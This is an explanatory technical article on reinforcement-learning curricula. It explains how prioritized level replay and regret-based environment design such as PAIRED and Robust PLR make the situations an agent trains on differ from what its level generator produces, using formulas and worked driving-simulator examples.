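# What a world generator produces and what an agent actually trains on

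## How do the worlds a generator makes differ from the situations an agent trains on?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At every step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and a trajectory is the ordered record of the observations, actions and rewards in an episode.

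A program learning to drive in a simulator sees the road ahead, steers and brakes, and earns reward for progress along the route. If it trains on a single road, it could memorize that road and learn very little about driving. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, treats this overfitting to the training environments as a basic weakness of the method. The usual remedy is to have software generate a new route for each drive, with different bends, weather and traffic.

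Suppose one generated route in ten crosses an icy bridge. The agent may not spend a tenth of its practice on those routes, and it is even less likely to spend a tenth of its practice on ice. In supervised learning, a model learns from a fixed collection of examples, so anyone who inspects the collection sees more or less what the model will learn from. A reinforcement-learning agent, as Jiang points out, generates its own training data by acting. Inspecting the routes therefore shows where the agent could drive, but not the driving it will learn from.

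### Levels and the generators that make them

A level is one specific world or task instance, such as one route in the simulator with its weather and traffic. The word comes from video games, but Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2021), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, use it for any instance with its own configuration of the things that can vary. For a robot arm that stacks blocks, a level might be the blocks' starting positions and the arrangement to build. For the card game Hanabi, it is the order of the deck.

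A generator is any process that produces levels. The oldest kind is procedural. Ordinary code turns an identifier, usually a random seed, into a layout, and the same seed always gives the same layout. A language model can also write environments as code. Jiang suggests in a footnote that a language model trained on very large amounts of code could approximate the space of all tasks that a program can express.

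The third kind is a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what the agent will observe next from what it has seen and done. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained one on recorded play of simple video games, then trained agents entirely inside its predictions. A level there is a starting state taken from the recordings and a number of steps to run the model forward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) applies the idea to text. Its language model predicts, for instance, what a computer terminal would print after a command, and it simulated about 4,000 environments for training agents. A level in this system amounts to an initial state (operating system, installed packages, free disk space) and sometimes an added condition, such as a disk that fills up halfway through an installation.

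Commercial systems are moving the same way. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* reports that Google DeepMind tested its SIMA agent inside the world model Genie 3. The company now presents the successor, Genie 4, partly as a source of training environments for robots and agents, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*. These models generate each frame only in response to an action, so much of the level does not exist until the agent goes there.

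The generator distribution, also called the generator's marginal distribution, is how often a generator produces each kind of level when sampled on its own, with no agent and no rule for choosing among the results. For the driving simulator, it is 90% ordinary routes and 10% icy ones. A generator audit inspects levels sampled directly from the generator, so it estimates this distribution but not the distribution at any later stage.

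### What happens between the generator and the agent

Many training runs add a curriculum, a rule that decides which level the agent plays next, usually based on how the agent has been doing. Prioritized level replay (PLR), a curriculum that Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel introduced, returns more often to levels from which the agent seems to have more to learn. In a replay, the agent plays a new episode on an old level with its current policy, rather than training on a recording of the old episode. A fresh draw is a new level from the generator.

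The level-draw distribution is the share of training episodes that the curriculum gives to each level over a stated period. Suppose the driving curriculum alternates fresh draws with replays, and nine in ten replays are of icy routes because the agent keeps failing there. Only one in ten routes the generator makes is icy, but half of all the agent's training drives are on icy routes.

The policy then determines what happens on the route. In the formalism of *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024), an environment defines a distribution over trajectories only when combined with a policy. On the same level, a driver who brakes before the bridge spends a few moments on the ice, one who skids spends many, and one who cannot get out of the car park spends none.

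The agent learns from the training distribution, which is the share of each situation among the steps that the learning algorithm uses to update the agent. A situation can be any condition that an observer could recognise in a step, such as "wheels on ice" or "oncoming lorry". Levels and situations are different kinds of thing, and much confusion about training data comes from treating a count of one as a count of the other.

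### Three counts that people confuse

Descriptions of training runs often give a single number for the amount of experience. It may be the number of levels generated, levels played or steps used in updates, and these can differ by orders of magnitude.

The number of levels a generator can make is usually the most impressive figure and the least informative. In one set of maze experiments, Jiang and colleagues gave their PLR agent 6,000 training levels out of the roughly 4 billion the generator could make, or 0.00015%. Even with access to all of them, an agent would have played only a limited number before training stopped. It is also hard to infer the number of training steps from the number of levels played. The standard protocol for the easy setting of Procgen, a set of 16 procedurally generated video games, is 25 million steps on 200 levels. That is an average of 125,000 steps per level,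 but a curriculum can spread them very unevenly.

An agent can also play steps that it never trains on. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) built a variant of PLR in which the agent plays each fresh draw and receives a score on it, but the learning algorithm updates the policy only from replays. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) describes the fresh episodes in this variant as purely for evaluation.

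Jiang's settings for a later group of maze experiments show the size of the gap. The agent received 20,000 updates, each from 256 steps in each of 32 parallel copies of the maze, for a total of about 164 million steps. Under PLR it played 327 million steps, so half of them were never used in an update, which fits the replay rate of one half in those runs.

In large training runs with language-model agents, the number of environments does not show how evenly sessions were spread across them. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports on training across 147 environments, with an audit of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions every one to three days. If the sessions were spread evenly, each audit would cover roughly 70 to 700 per environment. The audits also track sessions lost to software errors, and an agent may have played most of such a session without any of it contributing to learning.

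### The training mix as a formula

The chain from generator to training steps fits in one line. Take a phase of training *t*, short enough that neither the curriculum nor the policy changes much within it. The share of steps that the agent spends in situation *s* is

$$
d_t(s) \;=\; \frac{\sum_{\ell} w_t(\ell)\; n_t(s,\ell)}{\sum_{\ell} w_t(\ell)\; L_t(\ell)}
$$

where the sums run over all levels ℓ, and

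- *w*(ℓ) is the level-draw share: the fraction of episodes in this phase that take place on level ℓ;
- *n*(*s*, ℓ) is the number of steps that the current policy spends in situation *s* during one episode on ℓ, on average;
- *L*(ℓ) is the average length of an episode on ℓ, in steps, under the same policy.

The formula comes from counting steps. Out of 1,000 episodes, about 1,000 × *w*(ℓ) are on level ℓ, and each has *n* steps in the situation out of *L* in total. We sum both counts over the levels and divide the first by the second, which cancels the 1,000. For a single level of fixed length, the formula reduces to *n*/*L*. This is the standard state-visitation distribution, which *Mapping Navigation Instructions to Continuous Control Actions with Position-Visitation Prediction* (2018) defines as the probability of being in a state, averaged over the steps of an episode. With a curriculum,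 it becomes a mixture over levels in which long episodes weigh more than short ones.

Some invented numbers for the driving simulator show the size of the effects. An auditor samples routes from the generator, a tenth of them icy, and drives them competently. Every drive takes 100 steps, and an icy route puts the car on ice for 5 of them, so the auditor spends 0.1 × 5 / 100, or 0.5%, of all steps on ice.

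At this stage of training, the agent reaches the bridge, loses control, slides for 20 steps and crashes. Icy drives therefore end after 60 steps, while ordinary drives still last 100. The curriculum has raised icy routes to half of all drives, so the agent spends (0.5 × 20) / (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60) = 10/80, or 12.5%, of its steps sliding. Icy routes make up 50% of the episodes but only 37.5% of the steps, because the crashes cut them short.

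Three conditions would make the auditor's figure and the agent's agree:

- the curriculum draws levels as the generator does, so that *w* is simply the generator distribution;
- the auditor explores as the agent does at that stage of training, so that *n* and *L* are the same for both;
- the learning algorithm uses every step that the agent plays.

A slightly weaker version of the last condition is enough, because an algorithm that discards steps at random, or makes several passes over every batch, does not change the shares. Discarding all fresh draws does change them. In the driving example, 90% of the replays are icy, and if only replays count, the share of ice among the steps used is (0.9 × 20) / (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 60), or about 28%, against 12.5% among the steps played. To get the training distribution from the formula in such a case, one has to compute *w* over only the episodes that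 feed updates.

When a condition fails, the two figures can match only by chance. For example, a curriculum might double the share of icy routes just as the agent learns to cross the ice in half the time. An auditor who finds that the figures match for one situation therefore has no reason to expect them to match for the next.

### The amplification ratio, and why it moves

The amplification ratio of a situation is its frequency in training divided by its frequency in generator samples. For ice, at the stage just described and with every step in use, the ratio is 12.5% / 0.5% = 25. A factor of five comes from the curriculum, which makes half of the drives icy instead of a tenth, and the other factor of five comes from the agent's skidding and crashing.

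Both frequencies must be in the same unit. If an auditor looks at the routes without driving them and reports that 10% of levels contain ice, that figure can't be compared with ice's 12.5% share of training steps, because one is a share of levels and the other a share of steps. The resulting amplification of 1.25 is not evidence that the training mix is close to the generator's. The ratio is also undefined for any situation the auditor never meets. A careful driver will never record "sliding backwards off the bridge", however many routes the generator supplies, but a clumsy agent may be in that situation for much of its training.

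No single ratio describes a whole run, since *w*, *n* and *L* all change as the agent learns. The driving example, carried from the first drives to the last, looks like this:

| Stage | Icy share of drives | Steps on ice per icy drive | Length of icy / ordinary drive | Share of steps on ice | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's test drives | 10% | 5 | 100 / 100 | 0.5% | – |
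| Agent hits the kerb before it reaches any bridge | 10% | 0 | 30 / 30 | 0% | 0 |
| Agent reaches the bridge and skids | 50% | 20 | 60 / 100 | 12.5% | 25 |
| Agent has mastered ice; curriculum has moved on | 5% | 5 | 100 / 100 | 0.25% | 0.5 |

The generator is the same in every row.

Real runs show this kind of change, though usually in one part of the formula at a time. *n* can change even without a generator or curriculum. *Live in the Moment* (2022) plots the states and actions that successive policies visit in two standard simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and finds that the visited states and actions differ greatly at different points in training. Each policy in that paper acts for only 250 steps, so a run of 50,000 steps contains 200 policies.

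Güzel and colleagues provide evidence of the curriculum's part in this difference. They froze their world model before the agent's training began, so the generator could not change. A form of PLR picked the starting states for half of the training iterations, while the other half used random starting states and episode lengths to explore and to refresh the pool. On CoinRun, a platform game, the picked episodes were at first about as long as the random ones, but they became substantially longer after about 4 million of the 5 million training steps. Episode length is part of what defines a level in that system, so *w* had drifted towards levels with a larger *L*, and the late training mix contained more of what happens far from the start.

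An agent therefore has a sequence of training distributions, one for each stage. A figure for the whole run is their average, weighted by the number of steps in each stage. If the agent's three stages in the table had the same number of steps, ice would make up 4.25% of the total, an amplification of 8.5. These figures describe the pooled data accurately but don't match any individual stage.

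## How does prioritized level replay change which levels an agent meets?

In the formula for the training mix, prioritized level replay (PLR) changes *w*(ℓ), the share of episodes that each level gets, and leaves the generator and the learning algorithm unchanged. Jiang and colleagues assume only that the generator returns the same level whenever it receives the same identifier. For each level the agent has met, PLR stores a score that estimates how much the agent could learn from playing the level again, and the number of the episode in which the agent last played it.

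Prioritized level replay dates from 2021, but researchers still use its sampling rule almost unchanged. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) applies it to environments written as program code, Güzel and colleagues apply it inside a learned world model, and *Avalon-M1* applies it to tasks for language-model agents.

### Fresh draw or replay

Before each episode, PLR randomly selects either a fresh draw or a replay. When the training set is finite, the probability of a replay equals the fraction of the set the agent has met. The first episode is therefore always a fresh draw, and once the agent has met every level, every episode is a replay. With 200 levels, this takes about 1,200 episodes on average. Even at 1,000 steps per episode, that would be less than 5% of a run of 25 million steps. For almost the whole run, then, the replay rule alone determines the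 level-draw distribution.

When a generator's output is practically unlimited, PLR instead keeps the probability of a replay constant and stores levels in a buffer of limited size. Once the buffer is full, a new level can only replace the buffered level with the lowest replay probability, and only if the new level has a higher score.

### The value-loss score

Many reinforcement-learning agents learn a value function alongside the policy. The value function *V*(*s*) predicts how much reward the agent will collect from situation *s* onwards, with each later reward discounted by a factor γ per step. After every step, the algorithm can compare the prediction with the reward *r* that arrived and the prediction for the next situation. The difference is the temporal-difference error:

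$$
\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)
$$

It is positive when the step went better than predicted. A single error is a shaky measure, because it relies on the agent's own prediction for the next situation, which may also be wrong. PLR therefore uses the generalized advantage estimate, which adds up the errors from step *t* to the end of the episode and gives later errors less weight:

$$
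A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots
$$

A level's score is the average size of this estimate over the *T* steps of the latest episode on that level:

$$
S = \frac{|A_1| + |A_2| + \dots + |A_T|}{T}
$$

The parameter λ controls how fast the weights fall. Taking the absolute value makes good and bad surprises count equally instead of cancelling out. Jiang and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm. In their version of PPO, the size of *A*ₜ is the gap between the agent's prediction and its training target, so they call the score the value loss.

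A simple case shows which levels score high. Suppose that a driving agent earns a reward of 1 for arriving and nothing otherwise, and set γ and λ to 1. Most terms in *A*ₜ then cancel, leaving the reward the agent got minus the reward it predicted at step *t*. Suppose also that the agent completes a certain icy route with probability *p*, and that its value function correctly predicts *p* throughout the drive. The prediction is off by 1 − *p* when the agent arrives and by *p* when it crashes, so the expected score is

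$$
p(1-p) + (1-p)\,p = 2p(1-p)
$$

The score is 0 for a route the agent never completes or always completes, because in both cases the agent correctly predicts its reward. The score peaks at 0.5 when the agent completes the route half the time, and falls to 0.18 when it completes it 10% or 90% of the time. As the agent improves, it begins to complete routes it used to fail and reliably completes those it used to complete only sometimes, so harder routes then get the highest scores.

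Jiang and colleagues call their version of this argument the Value Correction Hypothesis. They propose that, when rewards are rare, prioritizing levels with high value loss helps the agent learn faster and do better on new levels. In his later thesis, Jiang describes the justification for the score as heuristic.

### When the score picks the wrong levels

The argument assumes the agent can predict its own success on each level. Suppose instead that the icy routes all look alike to the agent, and it predicts 0.8 on every one. Then a route that nobody could complete because its bridge has collapsed scores 0.8, while a route the agent completes half the time scores only 0.5.

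Randomness within a level causes a similar problem. *Return Dispersion as an Estimator of Learning Potential for Prioritized Level Replay* (Korshunova, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent in the middle of a long corridor with a goal hidden at one end or the other. Even an agent that searches perfectly can't predict how long the search will take, so the level's value loss stays high after there is nothing left to learn. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), which used the same kind of error to choose individual past steps for retraining, had already warned about steps that can't be learned.

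A low score can also be misleading, because an agent may predict its return on a level accurately only because it has memorized that level. To bring its prediction error on the training levels to zero, the agent has to recognize each one individually. In *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning*, Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023) argue that PLR works mainly because it plays low-loss levels less, and so avoids collecting more data from levels the agent has begun to memorize. In their experiments, value-loss sampling improved performance on unseen levels much more than on training levels, which fits their explanation better than it fits a general gain in learning speed.

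All else equal, the score also favours levels with short episodes. With the settings that Jiang and colleagues used (γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95), a surprise at the end of an episode has only about a third of its weight 20 steps earlier and almost none 100 steps earlier. If the prediction is constant until that final surprise, a 20-step episode scores about three times as high as a 100-step episode with a surprise of the same size.

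### From scores to probabilities

PLR sorts the levels it has stored by score and gives each a probability that depends on its rank, with the highest score at rank 1:

$$
P_S(\ell_i) = \frac{\left(1/\mathrm{rank}(S_i)\right)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j \left(1/\mathrm{rank}(S_j)\right)^{1/\beta}}
$$

The temperature β controls how strongly PLR favours the top-ranked levels. At β = 1, the top level is twice as likely as the second and ten times as likely as the tenth. Lower temperatures make these differences larger.

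Scores go out of date because each describes the agent as it was when it last played the level. A level that was hopeless a million steps ago may be at the edge of the agent's ability now, but its stored score will stay low until the agent plays it again. PLR therefore adds a second distribution, in which each level's probability is proportional to its staleness, the number of episodes since the agent last played it:

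$$
P_C(\ell_i) = \frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}
$$

Here *c* is the current episode number and *C*ᵢ is the number of the last episode on level *i*. If the agent last played three levels 1, 10 and 50 episodes ago, they get 2%, 16% and 82% of these draws. The probability of replaying a level mixes the two distributions, with a staleness weight ρ between 0 and 1:

$$
P_{\text{replay}}(\ell_i) = (1-\rho)\,P_S(\ell_i) + \rho\,P_C(\ell_i)
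$$

### How 1% of levels becomes 18% of episodes

Suppose a buffer holds 1,000 levels, and ten of them are of type X, such as routes over an icy bridge. Type X also makes up 1% of what the generator produces. The ten type X levels currently have the ten highest scores. The temperature is 1, the staleness weight is 0.1, all levels are equally stale, and half of all episodes use new levels drawn from the generator.

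At this temperature, each level's weight is 1 divided by its rank. The weights of ranks 1 to 10 add up to 2.93, and those of all 1,000 ranks add up to 7.49. Type X therefore gets:

- 2.93 / 7.49, or 39%, of the score-based draws;
- 0.9 × 39% + 0.1 × 1%, or 35%, of the replays;
- 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 1%, or 18%, of the episodes.

If the algorithm trains only on replays, as in a later variant of PLR, type X makes up 35% of the training episodes.

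If the agent then masters type X, its ten levels fall to the bottom of the ranking. They now get 0.13% of score-based draws, 0.22% of replays and 0.6% of episodes. The type's share of episodes has fallen by a factor of 30, although the generator is the same. PLR had raised that share to eighteen times the generator's 1%, but it cannot lower it below 0.5%, because half of the episodes are fresh draws and 1% of those are of type X. Once the agent has met every level in a finite training set, there are no more fresh draws, and the bottom ten levels get only 0.22% of episodes.

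Assuming equal staleness has little effect on the result for the top ten levels. The agent plays them so often that they would be less stale than the rest, but even if they were never drawn for staleness, their share of replays would fall by only 0.1 percentage points.

PLR uses only the ranks of the scores, so the size of a lead makes no difference. If every type X level scores 0.22 and all the others score just under 0.20, type X still gets 39% of score-based draws. Jiang and colleagues also tested probabilities proportional to the scores, which would give type X 1.1% in this case. They found that the two rules gave comparable normalized returns, but preferred ranks because the gap between training and test performance was smaller.

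With an unlimited generator, selection for the buffer can further raise type X's share of episodes. After 10,000 fresh draws, the agent has met about 100 levels of type X. If these all score higher than everything else, they all stay in the buffer and make up 10% of it, but account for 63% of replays and 32% of episodes. An auditor who inspects the buffer would find type X ten times as often as in generator samples, but would still underestimate how often the agent plays it.

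### What a low temperature does

The example's temperature of 1 matches some later work. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) uses it for PLR on mazes, and *Avalon-M1* uses it with a staleness weight of 0.05. But Jiang and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1 in their main experiments, with a staleness weight of 0.1 on Procgen and 0.3 on the mazes. At a temperature of 0.1, each level's weight is 1 divided by its rank to the tenth power, so the second-ranked level gets less than a thousandth of the first's weight. The table keeps the other settings of the type X example.

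| Temperature | Top level's share of score-based draws | Type X's share of score-based draws | Type X's share of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 100% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 94% | 43% |
| 1 | 13% | 39% | 18% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 8% | 4% |

With the Procgen settings, once the agent has met every level, the top-ranked level has about a 90% chance of being drawn next. PLR updates the level's score after every episode. If the agent does about as well as it predicted, the level drops down the ranking and another takes its place, so the draws can spread across many levels over thousands of episodes. The formula gives the probabilities only for the next draw, so an auditor who wants the distribution over a longer period has to count the levels that the agent actually played.

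Such a steep ranking also makes the staleness term essential. With a staleness weight of 0, PLR did considerably worse on Procgen than uniform sampling, which plays all training levels equally often. Staleness alone also did worse, and Jiang and colleagues saw gains only when they combined staleness with the ranking.

The best temperature seems to depend on the size of the run. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz and colleagues, 2026) trained driving agents on 1,000 to 80,000 recorded traffic scenarios and got better results with temperatures above the usual range of 0.1 to 1. Each policy update used more than half a million interactions and changed the policy so much that the stored scores quickly went out of date. A higher temperature spreads the draws more evenly across scenarios, so they depend less on the exact order of old scores.

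### The 2021 experiments

The main test followed the standard protocol for Procgen's easy setting (200 levels and 25 million steps per game). Jiang and colleagues trained ten agents per game with PLR and ten with uniform sampling, then tested the final agents on levels they had never met. PLR raised the test return by 28% on average. The gains in final test return or speed of learning were statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games. Combining PLR with an existing method that alters the agent's images during training raised the average gain to 76%.

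The gain varies widely between games. In BigFish, the test return rose from 3.7 to 10.9, but in Maze it stayed at 5.5. BigFish, Plunder and Leaper together account for about 20 of the 28 percentage points of average gain, and without BigFish it would be 17%.

The researchers also chose the temperature and staleness weight by comparing test returns on these same games, which could inflate PLR's measured gains. The hard setting, with 500 levels and 200 million steps, is a better check because they reused the values chosen for the easy setting. PLR's average gain there was 35%, with five runs per game.

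Procgen levels carry no difficulty label, so these results don't show how hard the levels PLR selected were. To measure that, Jiang and colleagues used MiniGrid, a set of small grid mazes graded by difficulty. In one environment, the agent crosses one to four rooms to reach a goal. In the others, it has to get through locked doors, and in harder levels the key is under a box or a ball blocks the door. Each training set had about 1,000 levels of each difficulty, so uniform sampling would give every difficulty the same share throughout training. PLR had no access to the difficulty labels.

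The plots of replay probability show PLR favouring easier levels early in training and gradually shifting to harder ones. On the obstructed mazes with six difficulties, PLR found no useful order for about the first 4,000 updates, then began to favour harder levels. The main text shows one randomly chosen run per environment, and Appendix B adds two more runs with the same pattern. Three runs are enough to show that the shift was not a fluke, but they give only a rough idea of how much its timing varies. The plots show how likely levels are to be replayed, not their share of training steps.

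Across the MiniGrid environments, PLR's test return was on average 24% higher than uniform sampling's. In the rooms environment, final returns were nearly equal (0.81 against 0.80), so PLR's benefit there was mainly faster learning. On the mazes with six difficulties, PLR trained on a small fixed set of levels did better than uniform sampling from every level the generator could make.

Appendix B also reports runs in which PLR itself drew from the full level distribution and kept only the highest-scoring levels in a buffer. It beat uniform sampling in both environments tested, with three runs each. In the rooms environment, where half of the episodes were replays, buffer size hardly mattered. In the easier obstructed mazes, where 95% of the episodes were replays, small buffers did worse, and a buffer of 500 levels did not beat uniform sampling. Under the settings of those maze runs, a type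 of level that makes up 1% of the buffer but has the ten highest scores would get about 67% of episodes as long as its scores stayed the highest.

These results are from 2021, on small games and mazes, and the value-loss score has done less well in some later work. When Koprulu and colleagues trained on 1,000 driving scenarios, PLR with most other scores reached a 99% success rate on unseen scenarios a billion steps before uniform sampling did. With the original value loss, PLR's return was only slightly higher than uniform sampling's. They attribute this to the score's use of the absolute value. Episodes in their simulator continue after a collision, so the penalties for crashing add up and give a scenario a high score whether or not the agent can learn from it. The score did better when they trained on 10,000 scenarios.

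### Other scores select other levels

PLR works with any score, and the choice of score determines which levels the agent trains on most. One alternative is success-rate variance, *p*(1 − *p*), which needs several episodes on a level but no value function. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) notes that this equals the variance of the return when an episode can only succeed or fail. In the simple driving case with accurate predictions, success-rate variance is also half the expected value loss, so the two scores rank levels identically.

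Korshunova and colleagues tested two measures of how much the return varies over 12 episodes on the same level. The standard deviation again ranks levels by how close the agent is to succeeding half the time. The coefficient of variation divides the standard deviation by the average return, so it gives the highest scores to levels the agent almost never solves. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) gives priority to the levels with the lowest return. The table compares four of these scores for a reward of 1 per success, with the low-return score written as 1 minus the average return.

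| Episodes solved out of 12 | Expected value loss, if predictions are accurate | Success-rate variance | Coefficient of variation | Low-return score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (by convention) | 1 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 3.3 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.08 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coefficient of variation ranks the level solved once highest, while the low-return score ranks the unsolved level highest, even if it is impossible to solve. On Procgen, neither the standard deviation nor the coefficient of variation beat the value loss on average. Both did at least as well as the value loss in the six games that give a single reward for completing a level, where the reasoning behind them applies best. The coefficient of variation did especially badly in Plunder, perhaps because it chose levels that were too hard from the start. Both measures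 also required 12 extra episodes per level, which Korshunova and colleagues did not use for training.

In practice, an agent's value predictions are often inaccurate, and scores that should agree can select very different levels. Rutherford and colleagues examined PLR buffers filled by two scores that use these predictions to estimate regret. The agent solved about 85% of episodes on the buffered levels, and the average success-rate variance was only 0.01 to 0.02, out of a possible 0.25. If the agent had solved each level 85% of the time, the variance would have been about 0.13, so it must have nearly always or nearly never solved almost all the levels. Selecting levels directly by success-rate variance gave an average success rate of 59% and an average variance of 0.22. The researchers suspect the mismatch arose because the agent could see only part of its surroundings and therefore estimated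 values poorly.

Koprulu and colleagues ran PLR with seven different scores on the same 1,000 traffic scenarios and tracked the ten top-ranked scenarios during training. Scores based on regret, including the value loss, increasingly favoured traffic denser than the dataset's average, while scores based on success rates shifted towards sparse traffic. This shift is partly because a scenario's success rate is the share of its cars that reach their goals. One failure among three cars gives a variance of 0.22, while one among thirty gives 0.03. Late in training, when failures are rare, the scenarios with few cars therefore rank highest.

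## What happens when the curriculum searches for high regret or edits levels?

Prioritized level replay (PLR) chooses among levels that the generator has already made. In 2020, Michael Dennis and colleagues proposed a broader approach, unsupervised environment design. A process called the teacher picks or builds levels for a learning agent, the student, and adapts them as the student improves. Many of these teachers look for levels with high regret, where the student does much worse than it could.

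Some teachers only reweight the levels that a generator already produces, while others create levels that it would almost never produce. Both kinds change *w*(ℓ), the share of episodes on each level. But a teacher that creates levels can make *w*(ℓ) large for a level that makes up practically none of the generator's samples. An auditor could not realistically draw enough samples from the generator to find such a level.

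### The game between teacher and student

Regret on a level ℓ is the best return that any policy could get there, minus the return of the student's policy π:

$$
\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\ell) \;=\; \max_{\pi^*} V_\ell(\pi^*) \;-\; V_\ell(\pi)
$$

Here *V*ℓ(π) is the average return of policy π on level ℓ.

A teacher that simply looked for low returns could build roads with collapsed bridges all day, and the student would learn nothing from them. Such a road has no regret, because the best possible driver fails on it too. Some invented returns for the driving simulator show how the choice works:

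| Road | Best possible driver | Fast driver | Careful driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Icy | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Collapsed bridge | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A teacher that maximizes regret sends the fast driver onto ice, where its regret is 0.5, and the careful driver onto dry roads, where its regret is 0.2. The careful driver therefore has the smaller worst-case regret. A minimax regret policy is one with the smallest possible worst-case regret.

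But if the generator makes 90% dry and 10% icy roads, the fast driver averages 0.91 and the careful driver only 0.77. So a student that does well in the teacher's game can do worse on the generator's own mix, even when everything works as intended.

Dennis and colleagues showed that the student follows a minimax regret policy if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither teacher nor student could do better by changing its strategy alone. But training may never reach that equilibrium. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* that systems of several learning agents do not always converge.

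### PAIRED builds levels with a learned teacher

Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains two students and a teacher at once. The protagonist is the student that the developers care about, and the antagonist is a second student that plays the same levels. The teacher is a network that sets each level's free parameters, such as the positions of the obstacles in a maze. Both students learn to maximize their returns, and the teacher's reward is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's.

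The antagonist stands in for the best possible policy. If the antagonist completes a route 70% of the time and the protagonist 30%, the teacher estimates a regret of 0.4, but the true regret is 0.7 if the best possible policy would always complete the route. A route that both agents always fail gives the teacher no reward, whether it is impossible or just too hard for now. When the protagonist catches up on one kind of level, the teacher no longer gets a reward for it and has to find another kind, which should produce a series of increasingly complex levels.

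In PAIRED, the teacher generates levels rather than reweighting them, and the levels it builds change throughout training. An auditor who samples random mazes would learn nothing about which mazes the teacher builds. Sampling the finished teacher would show only the mazes it builds at the end, so the auditor would need copies of the teacher from many stages of training.

Searching for high regret does not always produce harder levels. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang et al.) compares tracks from several methods in a car-racing game. Random generation gave tracks of average complexity with few sharp turns. PAIRED often exploited differences between its two students and built simple tracks that happened to favour the antagonist. The paper also describes PAIRED's teacher as slow to adapt, because it changes only through gradual updates to its network while the students keep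 changing.

### Robust PLR trains only on replays

In the same paper, Jiang and colleagues also showed that PLR fits into this game. A random generator proposes levels, and PLR acts as a second teacher that curates them. They treat purely random generation, known as domain randomization, as a teacher whose payoff is the same for every level.

Original PLR also trains on fresh draws, and these pull the student towards policies that do well on typical random levels. Jiang and colleagues put a limit on the damage. Suppose that PLR ranks levels by true regret, replays with probability *p*, and all returns lie between *B*⁻ and *B*⁺. At equilibrium, the student's worst-case regret is then at most this far above the smallest possible value:

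$$
2\,(B^+ - B^-)\,(1-p)
$$

With returns between 0 and 1 and a replay probability of one half, this comes to 1, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1. With a replay probability of 0.95, it comes to 0.1. If fresh draws never update the policy, the excess disappears.

Robust PLR, which learns only from replays, makes this change. It also replaces the value-loss score with an estimate of regret, because the value loss can, in the long run, favour policies with highly variable returns. Jiang and colleagues report that Robust PLR beat ordinary PLR on mazes and racing tracks unlike those in training, despite learning from less data.

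Robust PLR only reweights levels that came from the generator, so an auditor with enough samples would eventually find others like those the agent trains on, but the number of samples needed can be impractical. Suppose one in 100,000 random tracks has a run of hairpin bends. An auditor who inspects 1,000 tracks has a 1% chance of seeing one, while a training run with a million fresh draws includes about ten. If these ten become the top-ranked levels in a buffer of 1,000, they get 35% of replays under the settings of the earlier type X example. Since the agent trains only on replayed levels, hairpin tracks then make up 35% of training episodes, an amplification of 35,000 over their share of the generator's output.

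In the racing game, robust PLR picked the most challenging of the random tracks, which looked more like human-designed circuits than the generator's ordinary output. Jiang and colleagues also combined robust PLR with PAIRED in a method called REPAIRED, which replays levels that a PAIRED teacher has built. REPAIRED restored the complexity that PAIRED's tracks had lost.

### Why estimates have to stand in for regret

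In general, nobody can compute a level's true regret, because that requires knowing the return of the best possible policy on that level. A low return may mean either that the agent is weak or that the level doesn't allow a high one. PAIRED uses a second agent to distinguish these cases. Jiang and colleagues instead propose two estimates that use only the student's own record.

The positive value loss averages the same advantage estimates *A*ₜ as PLR's original score, but replaces the negative ones with zero, so only good surprises count:

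$$
\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\max(A_t,\,0)
$$

Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, compares the agent's predictions with the highest return *R*max that it has ever achieved on the level:

$$
\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\bigl(R_{\max}-V(s_t)\bigr)
$$

The positive value loss depends on the return the current policy achieves, which may be far below the best possible. MaxMC reduces this bias, because one lucky success shows that the level allows a high return.

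A third score, learnability, favours levels that the agent solves sometimes but not reliably, rather than levels with high regret. If *p* is now the agent's success rate on a level, the level's learnability is *p*(1 − *p*), the success-rate variance from the previous section. The table compares the scores for a driving agent that earns 1 for arriving, correctly predicts its chance of success throughout the drive and does not discount later rewards. In this example, MaxMC is assumed to have recorded at least one success on any route with a success rate above zero.

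| Route | True regret | MaxMC | Positive value loss | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Possible, never completed so far | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Completed 10% of the time | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
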